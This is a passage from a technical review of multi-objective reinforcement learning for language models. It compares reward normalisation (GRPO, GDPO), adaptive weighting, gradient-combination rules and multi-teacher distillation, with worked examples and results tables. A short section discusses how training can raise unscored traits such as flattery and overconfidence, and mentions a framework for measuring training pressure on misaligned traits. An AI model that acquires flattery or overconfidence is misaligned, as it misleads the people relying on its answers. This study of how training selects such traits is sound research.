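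The condition means that the gradient cannot be small while J is far below J*. Under gradient flow, J rises at the rate ‖∇J‖², so if the condition holds throughout training, the gap J* − J shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2μt). The condition does not require J to be concave. If μ is very small, training may nearly stop at a policy far from the best one, such as one that satisfies only the easy objectives.

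Their theorem gives a value for the constant:

μ = (1/2B) · ( s* · γ · p*/(1 − p*) − 2Bσ ).

Here p* is the probability that the policy gives the best completion, s* is that completion's score, and B is a positive constant. The Jacobian of the logits relates changes in the parameters to changes in the logits. Its largest singular value, σ, is the greatest effect that a parameter change of length one can have on the logits. γ is larger when the Jacobian is well conditioned, meaning that parameter changes in some directions don't affect the logits far more than changes in others.

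μ is larger when the best completion is already likely, when its score is high, and when the gradients of its tokens reinforce one another. The theorem assumes that scores are bounded and that token probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, both fairly mild conditions. It also makes the strong assumption that the token gradients are positively aligned, which is the main way differences between models enter the theory.

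One of several reasons to doubt that this explains the experiments is that μ may not be positive for realistic completions. If the best completion has 100 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole completion has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Unless γ is large enough to make up for this, the bracket is negative and the inequality holds trivially, because its left side is never negative.

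Another problem is that the condition concerns the total, not the separate objectives. Lu and Jiang point out that even with a favourable μ, one objective could still fall while the total rises. An unfavourable μ could explain why training stalls before it satisfies a hard objective, but accuracy in the mathematics runs rises and then falls.

The starting accuracies do not fit the explanation well either. Ministral-8B started at 0.74 and got worse, while Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 0.31 to 0.80 on one dataset and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another. This is only a crude test, because many completions can be correct and the best one must also be clear and short.

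No one has measured μ for these models, because the Jacobian terms take too much compute to calculate. Lu and Jiang tried an approximate training method based on the theory, projecting each token's gradient towards a shared direction, but it did not bring the improvement they hoped for. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for good convergence, but a model that doesn't meet them may still converge well.

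Answer length may be a simpler explanation. Among the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the four whose accuracy fell ended with answers of about 100 tokens, while Qwen3-8B-Base still used about 650. Answers also shrank, to about 210 tokens, in the one run that interfered on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy may fall when answers become too short for a model to work through the problem, and models may differ mainly in how quickly they shorten their answers. Training the same models without the conciseness reward would test this.

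### An easy reward can dominate without any conflict

An objective can also fail to improve because the model hardly ever earns its reward, while an easier reward supplies nearly all the training signal. No reward falls in this case, so comparing each reward with its peak will not detect the problem.

Groups of answers with identical scores produce no update under GRPO. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *COPO* that training can therefore stagnate once a model has mastered the simple problems and no longer samples any correct answers to the rest. Small models can get every answer wrong on most prompts.

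The experiments used a single reward for correctness, but the same thing can happen with two rewards. Suppose a policy uses the required format half the time and, independently, answers correctly 2 percent of the time. Training then raises the format rate to 99 percent. With equal weights and groups of eight, this has the following effects.

| | Before the policy learns the format | After |
|---|---|---|
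| Average total reward | 0.52 | 1.01 |
| Format's share of the score's variance | 93% | 34% |
| Groups with at least one correct answer | 15% | 15% |
| Groups with any variation in score | 99% | 21% |

The total reward has almost doubled, but correctness has not changed. At first nearly every group produces an update, and most of these updates concern format. Afterwards about four fifths of the groups produce no update, so the total reward levels off at roughly half its maximum.

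GRPO's division by the standard deviation further weakens the correctness reward early in training, while the format still varies. With large groups, a correct answer's advantage is initially about 1.9 higher than that of a wrong answer in the same format. Once the policy has learned the format, the difference is about 5.8, roughly three times as large.

Total reward can plateau because correct answers are rare or because the format reward interferes with learning correctness, and the two cases look alike on a chart. A control run that rewards only correctness can distinguish them. If correct answers are simply rare, the control will also learn slowly. If the format reward was holding correctness back, the control will do clearly better. It also helps to log the share of groups in which each reward varies, which adds negligible overhead. A low share for correctness shows that the policy rarely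 gets a chance to learn from that reward, whatever the weights.

An easy reward may also be useful, as the clarity-only runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base illustrate. A grader that can read only boxed answers cannot reward a correct answer until the model learns to use the box, so learning the format first makes the correctness reward easier to earn.

### Traits that no reward measures

Training can also change behaviour that nobody scores, such as flattery or overconfidence. A developer who can recognise a trait in sampled outputs can treat it as an objective with a weight of zero. Let z be 1 if an output shows the trait and 0 otherwise. The trait's frequency q is then the average of z, and the covariance law gives the first-order change in q as η · Cov(z, A), where A is the advantage. Since advantages average to zero within a group, the covariance is simply

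Cov(z, A) = q · Ā,

where Ā is the average advantage of outputs with the trait.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same product to predict how behaviours change during GRPO training. It starts from the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before reinforcement learning. In each batch, a behaviour found in a fraction q of the outputs gains κη · q · Ā in log-weight, which acts as a logit. Here κη is a constant for the training recipe.

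Both formulas contain the same covariance, but the covariance law applies it to a trait's frequency, while the Beam formula applies it to the logit, as the plain gradient does. The difference matters for rare traits. If two traits each have an average advantage of 0.5, but one appears in 2 percent of outputs and the other in 20 percent, their log-odds grow at similar rates under the covariance law, 0.51 and 0.63 per unit step. Under the Beam formula, the common trait gains log-weight ten times as fast as the rare one.

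The *Beam Model Technical Report* finds that a behaviour's frequency after supervised fine-tuning helps predict its later frequency, but that reinforcement learning can change that frequency greatly. Predictions that also used the behaviour's advantage under the reward were more accurate. The comparison of predicted and actual reward gains covers 318 training runs, far more than most of the experiments on starting policies do.

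Neither formula identifies the cause of a trait's advantage. Flattery could spread because a grader scores it highly, or because flattering answers also happen to be shorter and shorter answers earn more reward. The covariance would be the same in both cases, but changing the grader's instructions might fix only the first.

Questions like this motivate Trait Selection Decomposition, the framework for measuring training pressures that Apollo Research published on December 3, 2026. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training pipelines and models. The covariance law gives the total pressure on a trait to first order, so the natural use for a decomposition is to find which part of the training setup a developer should change. Van der Weij and his co-authors are mainly interested in misaligned traits, where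 they hope measurements can replace the qualitative arguments that now dominate the discussion.

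## Rebalancing rewards and gradients during training

A developer can protect a losing objective by changing the scale of the rewards, their weights, or the rule that combines their gradients. All three change how much each objective counts in the update, but they use different measurements to set that amount and need different amounts of extra computation.

### Normalising each reward separately

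GRPO normalises the total score within each group, which sets the overall size of the advantages but doesn't change the balance between the rewards. A reward that varies ten times as much as another within the group still has ten times the influence. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes computing a normalised advantage for each reward separately, then combining them. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of about 1/√K with the combined advantage, whatever its original scale.

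Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same idea with an extra step at the end. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, works as follows:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the reward's weight and add them up.
3. Normalise these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

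Suppose a group contains four answers, each scored 0 or 1 for accuracy and from 0 to 10 for brevity. The GDPO column leaves out step 3, which only rescales the advantages.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Sum | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest, correct | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| Long, correct | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.28 | +0.55 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | 6 | 6 | +0.28 | −0.55 |
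| Shortest, wrong | 0 | 8 | 8 | +1.39 | +0.34 |

Under GRPO, both correct answers have negative advantages, and accuracy's covariance with the advantage is −0.42. Under GDPO the covariance is +0.05, so the covariance law predicts a small rise in accuracy. Brevity also rises, but about a tenth as fast as under GRPO.

This holds for any two equally weighted rewards. If their correlation within the group is c, reward k has a covariance of σ_k(1 + c) with the GDPO advantage, which can't be negative. With three rewards the covariance can be negative, and a reward that has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two would still fall.

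GDPO can also distinguish outputs that GRPO treats alike. In a group of two outputs with two binary rewards, where one output earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. But GDPO doesn't break every tie. Liu and colleagues describe three outputs whose first rewards are (1, 1, 0) and second rewards are (0, 0, 1), so each output totals 1. They state that GDPO gives these outputs nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel, and all three advantages are zero.

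GDPO also preserves the effect of the weights, which GRPO's division can cancel. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an extreme case in which an extra reward for each step dominated the training of language model agents. Changing that reward's coefficient tenfold made no difference, and training collapsed at every setting. GDPO applies the weights after the division within the group, so they still affect how much one prompt counts relative to another.

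### What GDPO improves in practice

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and for the right format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8 percent accuracy and GRPO 30.2 percent, with 80.7 and 76.3 percent of outputs in the right format. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3 percent accuracy, but the model never used the right format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format probably had too little influence without the division, which amplifies the format reward on prompts where it is the only one that varies.

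The mathematics runs used one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The next table shows DeepSeek-R1-7B's results on AIME, the competition used in some of the earlier experiments. In the last two rows, an answer earned the length reward only if it was correct.

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
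| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO but still finished below the starting model. The same was true on AIME for the other two models in the study. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped during those steps. Under the covariance law, this drop cannot happen when GDPO weights the two rewards equally. The cause must therefore be something the law omits, such as brevity carrying over from one prompt to another, or a loss that averages over tokens, which gives long answers more influence.

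Making the length reward conditional on correctness improved accuracy more than GDPO alone did. The earlier example with three answers shows why. If brevity has twice the weight of accuracy but only correct answers can earn it, the scores of the long correct, short wrong and short correct answers change from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 0 and 3. The pushes on their logits become +0.10, −0.32 and +0.22, so accuracy rises from the first step. Control of length was weaker, with 12.3 percent of answers exceeding the limit instead of 0.2 percent. That is still far below the starting model's 85.6 percent, which suggests that most of the accuracy lost with the ordinary reward was avoidable.

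Normalisation works badly when a reward is noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's normalised gradient. All else being equal, this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's reward. GDPO has this problem with each reward because it normalises them separately. Suppose a reward model's scores within a group have a true standard deviation of 0.02, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.06. Noise then makes up 90 percent of their variance, yet GDPO gives these scores as much influence as a reliable accuracy reward, whereas they would hardly matter in a plain sum. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that removing the division by the standard deviation improves training with noisy, finely graded rewards but has little effect with binary mathematics rewards.

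*CorrGRPO* (2026) suggests a further correction for correlations between rewards. When combined with GDPO, the correction multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor. This changes the size of the step but not which objectives the step raises.

### Fixed weights and dynamic weights

The simplest way to protect a losing objective is to give it a larger fixed weight. In the earlier example, with gradients of lengths 1 and 3 and a cosine of −0.5, both objectives rise if w_1 is between 1.5 and 6 times w_2. Finding a good weight takes a training run for each candidate, and the effect of a weight can be hard to predict. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. With the conditional length reward, reducing the weight relaxed the limit more steadily.

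Raising the weight on one objective can also harm another that was doing well. On IFEval, a dataset of checkable instructions, Lu and Jiang raised the weight on helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.55. Helpfulness rose from 0.715 to 0.993, but the share of instructions the model followed fell from 0.693 to 0.612.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, adjust the weights during training instead. At each step they compute every objective's gradient and its influence,

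I_k = ⟨g_k, g_1 + … + g_K⟩.

The rule then multiplies each weight by exp(ηI_k/μ), where η is a learning rate and a larger μ makes the update smaller, and rescales the weights to sum to one. This is meant to favour objectives that help the others and still have a lot of room to improve.

But I_k is also the rate at which objective k would change if every weight were 1, so the rule shifts weight towards the objectives that are already rising fastest. In the example with lengths 1 and 3, the influences are −0.5 and 7.5. If both weights start at 0.5 and η/μ is 0.1, one update changes them to 0.31 and 0.69. The first objective was falling at a rate of 0.25 and now falls at 0.72. The rule therefore makes domination worse when an objective is already falling.

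This did not happen in the main experiments, which trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, the harder objective. Lu and colleagues compared the results with three fixed settings, averaging over each run's best trade-offs. Under GRPO, accuracy matched the best fixed setting at 0.836, and answers averaged 650 tokens, compared with at least 831 for the fixed settings. Under REINFORCE, accuracy was 0.802, while the fixed settings reached at most 0.764. Under RLOO, accuracy was 0.820, slightly below the best fixed setting's 0.830, but answers were shorter.

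The gains were limited on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy. Lu and Jiang also tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, one of the models with clear interference, and final accuracy was 0.361, almost the same as the 0.359 with equal weights. The method needs a gradient for each objective, although Lu and colleagues reduced the computation by using only the network's middle layers.

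A simpler version multiplies all the rewards by a bonus whenever a new checkpoint extends the Pareto front. The bonus is the same for every output in a group, so it should cancel when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The improvements reported with GRPO are therefore probably mostly due to chance. In one setting, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. Differences of that size between other methods may also be due to chance.

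### A controller based on covariance

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting), uses the covariance law to decide when an objective needs more weight. After each policy update, it does the following for every objective:

1. Compute the covariance, within each prompt, between the objective's reward and the advantages that the update used, leaving out clipped tokens. Average this over the batch.
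2. Update a running average, c̄, giving the new value a weight of 0.1.
3. Subtract c̄ from a chosen target. If the result is negative, use zero.
4. Multiply the objective's weight by the exponential of 0.05 times this shortfall.

An objective's weight can rise but never fall, although its share of the total falls when other weights rise. If every covariance is above its target, the weights don't change. COVER needs no separate gradients, so it adds almost no computation to training.

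The following results are averages over three seeds, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on the MATH-500 mathematics problems.

| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
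| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

With a covariance target of 0.40, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and the fall from peak accuracy shrank from 0.149 to 0.101. Conciseness dropped by 0.10, and the average answer grew from 116 to 189 tokens. At targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so the controller in effect followed a schedule that raised the accuracy weight at every step.

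A fixed weight might therefore have worked just as well. Lu and Jiang do not report a MATH-500 run with accuracy fixed at 74 percent of the weight. Training on accuracy alone, the closest comparison, finished at 0.535, so more weight on accuracy helps on this task.

Lu and Jiang tested fixed weights on IFEval, using the average weights from a COVER run. Models trained with COVER followed 71.4 percent of instructions, compared with 67.6 percent for models trained with the fixed weights, which Lu and Jiang take as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. However, the fixed weights were all within 0.02 of equal weighting. The difference in scores is also only about twice the standard deviation between seeds, so chance could explain much of it.

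COVER's single-run results look better than its averages. In one run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell 0.04 from its peak, compared with 0.14 under equal weights. At the default target of 0.15, the three-seed average shows no benefit. In another run, on MBPP's Python programs, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090 but lowered conciseness from 0.864 to 0.720.

The controller is too slow to prevent a sudden collapse. With a target of 0.15 and a covariance of zero, an objective's weight grows by only about 0.75 percent per step. On the XSum news summaries, coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, while its share of the weight rose only from 33 to 35 percent. Coverage finished at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under equal weights.

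High targets were also unreliable on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. A target of 0.10 raised average final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but a target of 0.20 gave 0.276, with a standard deviation of 0.247 over three seeds. A target of 0.40, the best for the smaller model, gave an average accuracy of 0.160 at step 210.

A small covariance can also mean that an objective is already satisfied, and COVER can't distinguish the two cases. On the safety dataset, it kept raising the weight on harmlessness, which was near its maximum from the start, until the weight reached about 70 percent of the total. This did no visible harm because harmlessness barely varied, but it could if a satisfied objective still had a noisy reward.

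### Combining the gradients

Methods that work on gradients come from multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced in 2009, computes the shortest weighted average of the gradients. With exact gradients, every objective rises along this vector unless it is zero.

PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes only the gradients that conflict. If ⟨g_1, g_2⟩ is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

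g̃_1 = g_1 − (⟨g_1, g_2⟩/‖g_2‖²) g_2
g̃_2 = g_2 − (⟨g_1, g_2⟩/‖g_1‖²) g_1

The update is g̃_1 + g̃_2. If the gradients have lengths 1 and 3 and the cosine between them is −0.5, their inner product is −1.5. Then g̃_1 = g_1 + g_2/6 and g̃_2 = g_2 + 1.5g_1, and the update is 2.5g_1 + 1.17g_2. The first objective now changes at a rate of 2.5 − 1.75 = 0.75, and the second at −3.75 + 10.5 = 6.75.

| Rule | Weight on g_1 | Weight on g_2 | Rate of first objective | Rate of second objective |
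|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| PCGrad | 2.5 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| Project only g_2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 5.25 |
| MGDA | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The third rule suits cases where the first objective has priority, because it leaves that objective's gradient intact. Each of the three alternatives to the plain sum is equivalent to choosing weights for that step, and all three weight ratios lie between 1.5 and 6, the range in which both objectives rise. When two objectives conflict, PCGrad gives objective k the rate ‖g_k‖²(1 − ρ²). With three or more objectives, removing one conflict can create another, so PCGrad no longer guarantees that every objective rises.

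MGDA depends heavily on the shortest gradient. If one objective is already at its maximum, or the policy never earns its reward, that objective's gradient is zero and MGDA stops updating the policy. When a gradient is short but not zero, the update can be no longer than that gradient, which may be mostly sampling noise. In Lu and Jiang's tests on IFEval, the model trained with MGDA reached a helpfulness of 1.000 but followed only 54 percent of instructions, compared with 69 percent for equal weights. In a single run on MATH-500, accuracy fell by 0.42 from its peak.

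### When the gradients do not conflict

PCGrad leaves gradients alone when their cosine is positive, even if one is much longer than the other. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, try to balance such gradients as well. Objective-wise reconciled policy gradient (ORPG) computes a clipped loss and a gradient for each of two objectives. If the cosine c is zero or positive, it combines the gradients in four steps:

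1. Keep each gradient's direction but replace its length with the square root of that length. Add the two results.
2. Rescale this vector to the length of the plain sum, g_1 + g_2.
3. Take a weighted average of the plain sum and the rescaled vector, with weights 1 − 0.25c and 0.25c.
4. Rescale the average to the length of the plain sum.

If the cosine is negative, ORPG uses PCGrad, or projects only the less important gradient when one objective has priority.

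ORPG's update differs only slightly from a plain sum. For gradients with lengths 1 and 3 and a cosine of 0.5, the plain sum gives rates of 2.5 and 10.5, while ORPG gives 2.54 and 10.46 and turns the update by about one degree. Even with lengths 1 and 10 and a cosine of 0.6, the update turns by only slightly more.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One set of runs rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness equally. The other rewarded correct math answers and, with lower priority, answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives averages over three training runs.

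| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 | 60.7% |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 | 59.4% |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 | 66.0% |
| Separate gradients, projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 | 66.2% |
| Separate gradients, balancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 | 65.5% |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 | 66.7% |

In the helpfulness and harmlessness runs, the average cosine between the gradients was positive through most of training. With a plain sum, it was 0.69 in the first third and 0.52 in the last, and no update had conflicting gradients. The projection-only runs had no conflicts either, so PCGrad never changed an update. The small difference between the plain-sum and projection-only rows must be chance.

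Balancing the gradients, by contrast, seems to have had a large effect on helpfulness. That is surprising for such a small change in direction, although small changes can add up over a run. ORPG's helpfulness score had a standard deviation of 0.0004 over three runs, which is remarkably small for independent training runs. The plain sum's was 0.073. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

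In mathematics, the plain sum scored 5.3 points higher than GRPO, and ORPG added just 0.6 more. Both the plain sum and ORPG calculate length advantages by comparing only the correct answers in a group, so a wrong answer gets no credit for being short. This method resembles the conditional length reward that worked well for Liu and colleagues, and is probably more important than the rule for combining gradients.

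These runs are also an independent test of GDPO, which did slightly better than GRPO on helpfulness and harmlessness but was less accurate in mathematics. Its answers were shorter, at 1,392 tokens compared with 1,568.

ORPG has to compute and store a full gradient for each objective. In the mathematics run, policy updates took 474 of the 789 seconds per step on eight H200 processors. Fang and colleagues give no timing for ordinary GRPO, so it is unclear how much time ORPG adds. They tested only two objectives, and the complete rule does not yet handle more than two.

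### Whether tuned fixed weights do as well

Researchers in multi-task learning have questioned whether elaborate methods are worth using. Kurin and colleagues argued in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) that adding up the losses, with the usual regularisation, performs as well as specialised optimisers. Xin and colleagues found in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) that trying different fixed weights gave trade-offs as good as those of specialised methods. They attributed many of those methods' reported gains to poorly tuned baselines.

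Recent comparisons on language models mostly support this view of gradient methods. PCGrad had nothing to correct in the helpfulness and harmlessness runs, and ORPG's advantage in mathematics was small. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang tested ten methods with three seeds each. Only equal weights, dynamic weighting and COVER kept all three objectives above 0.69, and they differed from one another by at most 0.03.

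The evidence on adaptive weights is less clear, because none of these studies tuned the fixed weights thoroughly. Lu and colleagues compared dynamic weighting with three fixed settings, and COVER's best mathematics result has no corresponding fixed-weight run. The interference under equal weights on Qwen3-1.7B-Base is also inconclusive, because each method had only one run there. A fair test would use as many runs to tune the fixed weights as to tune the adaptive method.

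Normalising each reward is harder to replace with fixed weights, because it changes the balance separately on every prompt, while a fixed weight is the same for all prompts. Liu and colleagues tried four values for the weight on length and found that GDPO balanced accuracy and length better than GRPO at all four.

Lu and colleagues also argue, on theoretical grounds, that fixed weights can't reach parts of the Pareto front that curve inwards. This objection is weaker when a policy can randomise. Choosing between two policies at random for each prompt gives the average of their expected rewards, which fills in any inward curve. However, a real network may not be able to represent every such mixture.

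Flat stretches of the front are a more definite problem. In the earlier example of detailed and short answers, any unequal weights push the policy towards always giving one kind of answer, while equal weights don't determine the split. A developer who wants a particular mixture has to specify it another way, such as by setting a minimum for one objective. The Lagrangian method in Lu and Jiang's comparison does this by raising an objective's weight while its average reward is below a target. The method isn't guaranteed to meet the target, and on IFEval conciseness finished at 0.58 against a target of 0.85.

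It makes sense for most developers to check the reward scales first, then make easy rewards conditional on the main one where appropriate, and then try a few fixed weights. Separate gradients are worth computing only if measurements on separate batches show a persistent conflict.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

| Symptom | Quantity at fault | Remedy | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
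| One reward varies much more than the others, or different rewards give the same advantage | Scale of each reward within a group | Normalise each reward first (GDPO) | Negligible | Amplifies noisy rewards; the policy may still learn the easy reward first |
| Short wrong answers gain probability | Reward that an output can earn without succeeding at the main task | Make the easy reward conditional on correctness | Negligible | Weaker control of the easy objective |
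| One objective declines gradually | Its weight | Larger fixed weight | One run per candidate weight | Can harm other objectives; the suitable range may be narrow |
| Objectives learn at different speeds | Weights that stay constant | Dynamic reward weighting | One gradient per objective | Can take weight away from a losing objective |
| An objective's covariance with the advantage is small | Its weight | COVER | Negligible | Too slow for a sudden collapse; high targets were unreliable at 7 billion parameters |
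| Gradients have a persistent negative cosine | Direction of the joint gradient | PCGrad or MGDA | One gradient per objective | PCGrad does nothing at positive cosines; MGDA stops if one gradient is zero |
| Cosines are positive but one gradient is much longer | Relative lengths of the gradients | ORPG | One gradient per objective | Little gain in mathematics; tested with only two objectives |

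## Separating the objectives or changing the starting policy

The remedies so far change how much each objective counts in the update. A developer can instead change the data the policy learns from, give each objective its own network, train the objectives one after another, or start from a different policy.

### Mixing in data from another policy

In the two-context bandit, a losing objective waits because its update is proportional to J(1 − J), which is zero at a success rate of zero. Schaul and colleagues note that this is no longer true if a tenth of the training actions are random. With two actions, half of the random ones are correct, so the share of samples with a correct action is 0.9J + 0.05, and the coupling factor becomes

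f(J) = (0.9J + 0.05)(1 − J).

At J = 0 this is 0.05. The table gives the time J_1 needs to reach one half once context 2 is fully learned.

| Starting J_1 | On-policy | With 10% random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 43 |
| 0.0001 | 5,009 | 66 |

Starting ten times lower now adds about 23 time units to the wait instead of multiplying it by ten. The shared bias still causes interference, but the interference is less harmful. From (0.05, 0.15), J_1 falls to about 0.036 instead of 0.0065, and it reaches one half after about 28 time units instead of 190.

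The drawback of the random actions is that the update no longer follows the gradient of J. If two actions in one context earned rewards of 1 and 2, training on this mixture without a baseline would settle on a policy that picks the better action only 95 percent of the time. The problem is worse in long tasks. With 20 steps and a 10 percent chance of a random action at each, only 12 percent of attempts would contain no random actions.

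For language models, random tokens would almost never form a correct solution. Larger groups have a better chance of including a success, but the samples still come from the current policy. In the puzzle experiments, larger groups also did worse for the same number of attempts. Adding solutions from people or from another model is the closer counterpart.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such demonstrations help more during reinforcement learning (RL) or before it. Several earlier papers had reported gains from mixing solutions by DeepSeek-R1 into RL. Limozin and colleagues found that many of them had compared their methods with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baselines that were weak, mostly because a software bug discarded part of each gradient.

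| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |
| SFT on the demonstrations | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |

The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks. On Llama, a method that added demonstrations to GRPO hardly improved its training reward in 500 steps, while RL after SFT started with a reward of about 60 percent. These runs rewarded only correctness, and most of the scores for mixed methods come from the original papers. Still, the gap on Llama is large enough to suggest that a developer with good demonstrations should usually use them for SFT before RL.

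### One network per objective, then distillation

Schaul and colleagues also suggested training a separate network for each objective and then distilling them into one, which means training a single network to imitate the others. Developers of language models now do this with multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD):

1. Train a shared starting model, usually with SFT.
2. Make a copy for each domain and train each copy on that domain's rewards. These specialists become the teachers.
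3. Start a student from the shared model, often after fine-tuning it on the teachers' answers.
4. Let the student answer prompts from every domain, and assign each prompt to the teacher for its domain.
5. At every token of the student's answer, compare the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's, and update the student to reduce KL(student‖teacher).

The last step often uses no reward, and the model learns from specialist teachers instead. *Motif 3* (2026) describes switching off the graders and learning from seven specialists. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five, including one for terminal use and one for web coding, and *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes four. Reflection's Beam model has only two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026)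 traces the method to MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that use it.

Distillation weakens the coupling without removing it. Take one context of the bandit, where the student acts correctly with probability J and the teacher with probability q. Reducing KL(student‖teacher) pushes the student's log-odds at a rate proportional to

J(1 − J) · [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(J/(1 − J))].

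With q = 0.99, the term in square brackets is 9.2 at J = 0.01 and 13.8 at J = 0.0001, so the student learns about ten times as fast as under the policy gradient, but the factor J remains. Supervised training on the teacher's answers gives a push of q − J, about 100 times the policy gradient's at J = 0.01 and 10,000 times at J = 0.0001. This is a good reason to fine-tune the student on the teachers' answers first. Beam's developers did so and found that fine-tuning alone did not match both teachers.

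Measurements on real models also suggest that the student should start close to its teachers. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined six specialists that had drifted far from their shared checkpoint. Plain MOPD recovered 30 percent of the specialists' average gain, and the best method of merging their parameters without further training recovered 42 percent. A fuller recipe that started from the average of all the models' parameters recovered 97 percent. Starting there increased the overlap between the student's most likely tokens and each teacher's. The recipe also changed how training chose prompts and weighted the teachers, so the starting point explains only part of the improvement.

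### Comparisons with joint training

*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* justifies MOPD by arguing that joint RL has to reconcile competing updates. Competing updates do not always reduce performance much. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, trained Qwen3-8B jointly on mathematics, instruction following and an agentic task. The joint model recovered 102 percent of the separate specialists' gains, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On three agentic tasks, it recovered 100 percent.

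MOPD and supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers reached nearly the same accuracy, although MOPD took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours. Liang and colleagues recovered only 11 percent with that kind of fine-tuning. The difference may come from how the specialists were trained. Xie and colleagues used RL alone, which tends to keep a model near its starting point, while Liang and colleagues used large-scale SFT followed by RL.

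Plain distillation also does little to push the student past its teachers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student learned four tasks from weaker specialists. With MOPD it quickly approached the specialists' average score of 44.7 and then levelled off. Joint RL improved more slowly but reached 47.7. A method that kept the task rewards and used each teacher only to decide which part of the reward gradient to amplify reached 58.8.

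Separate training is therefore easiest to justify when a developer has measured serious interference or wants different teams to develop domains in parallel. If a jointly trained model already matches the specialists, distillation adds work without solving a problem.

### Conflicts that remain after distillation

The student still has one set of parameters and follows a weighted sum of gradients, one for each teacher. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, plain MOPD lowered the student's score on agentic business tasks from 72.9 to 69.3, even though the teacher for those tasks scored 74.6.

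The weights can also be unequal by accident. If the loss averages over all tokens, a domain with 5,500-token answers has five times the influence of a domain with the same number of 1,100-token answers. Liang and colleagues averaged within each domain, then across domains. Even so, a final round of training raised general reasoning from 76.8 to 78.9 but lowered domain reasoning from 69.7 to 68.8.

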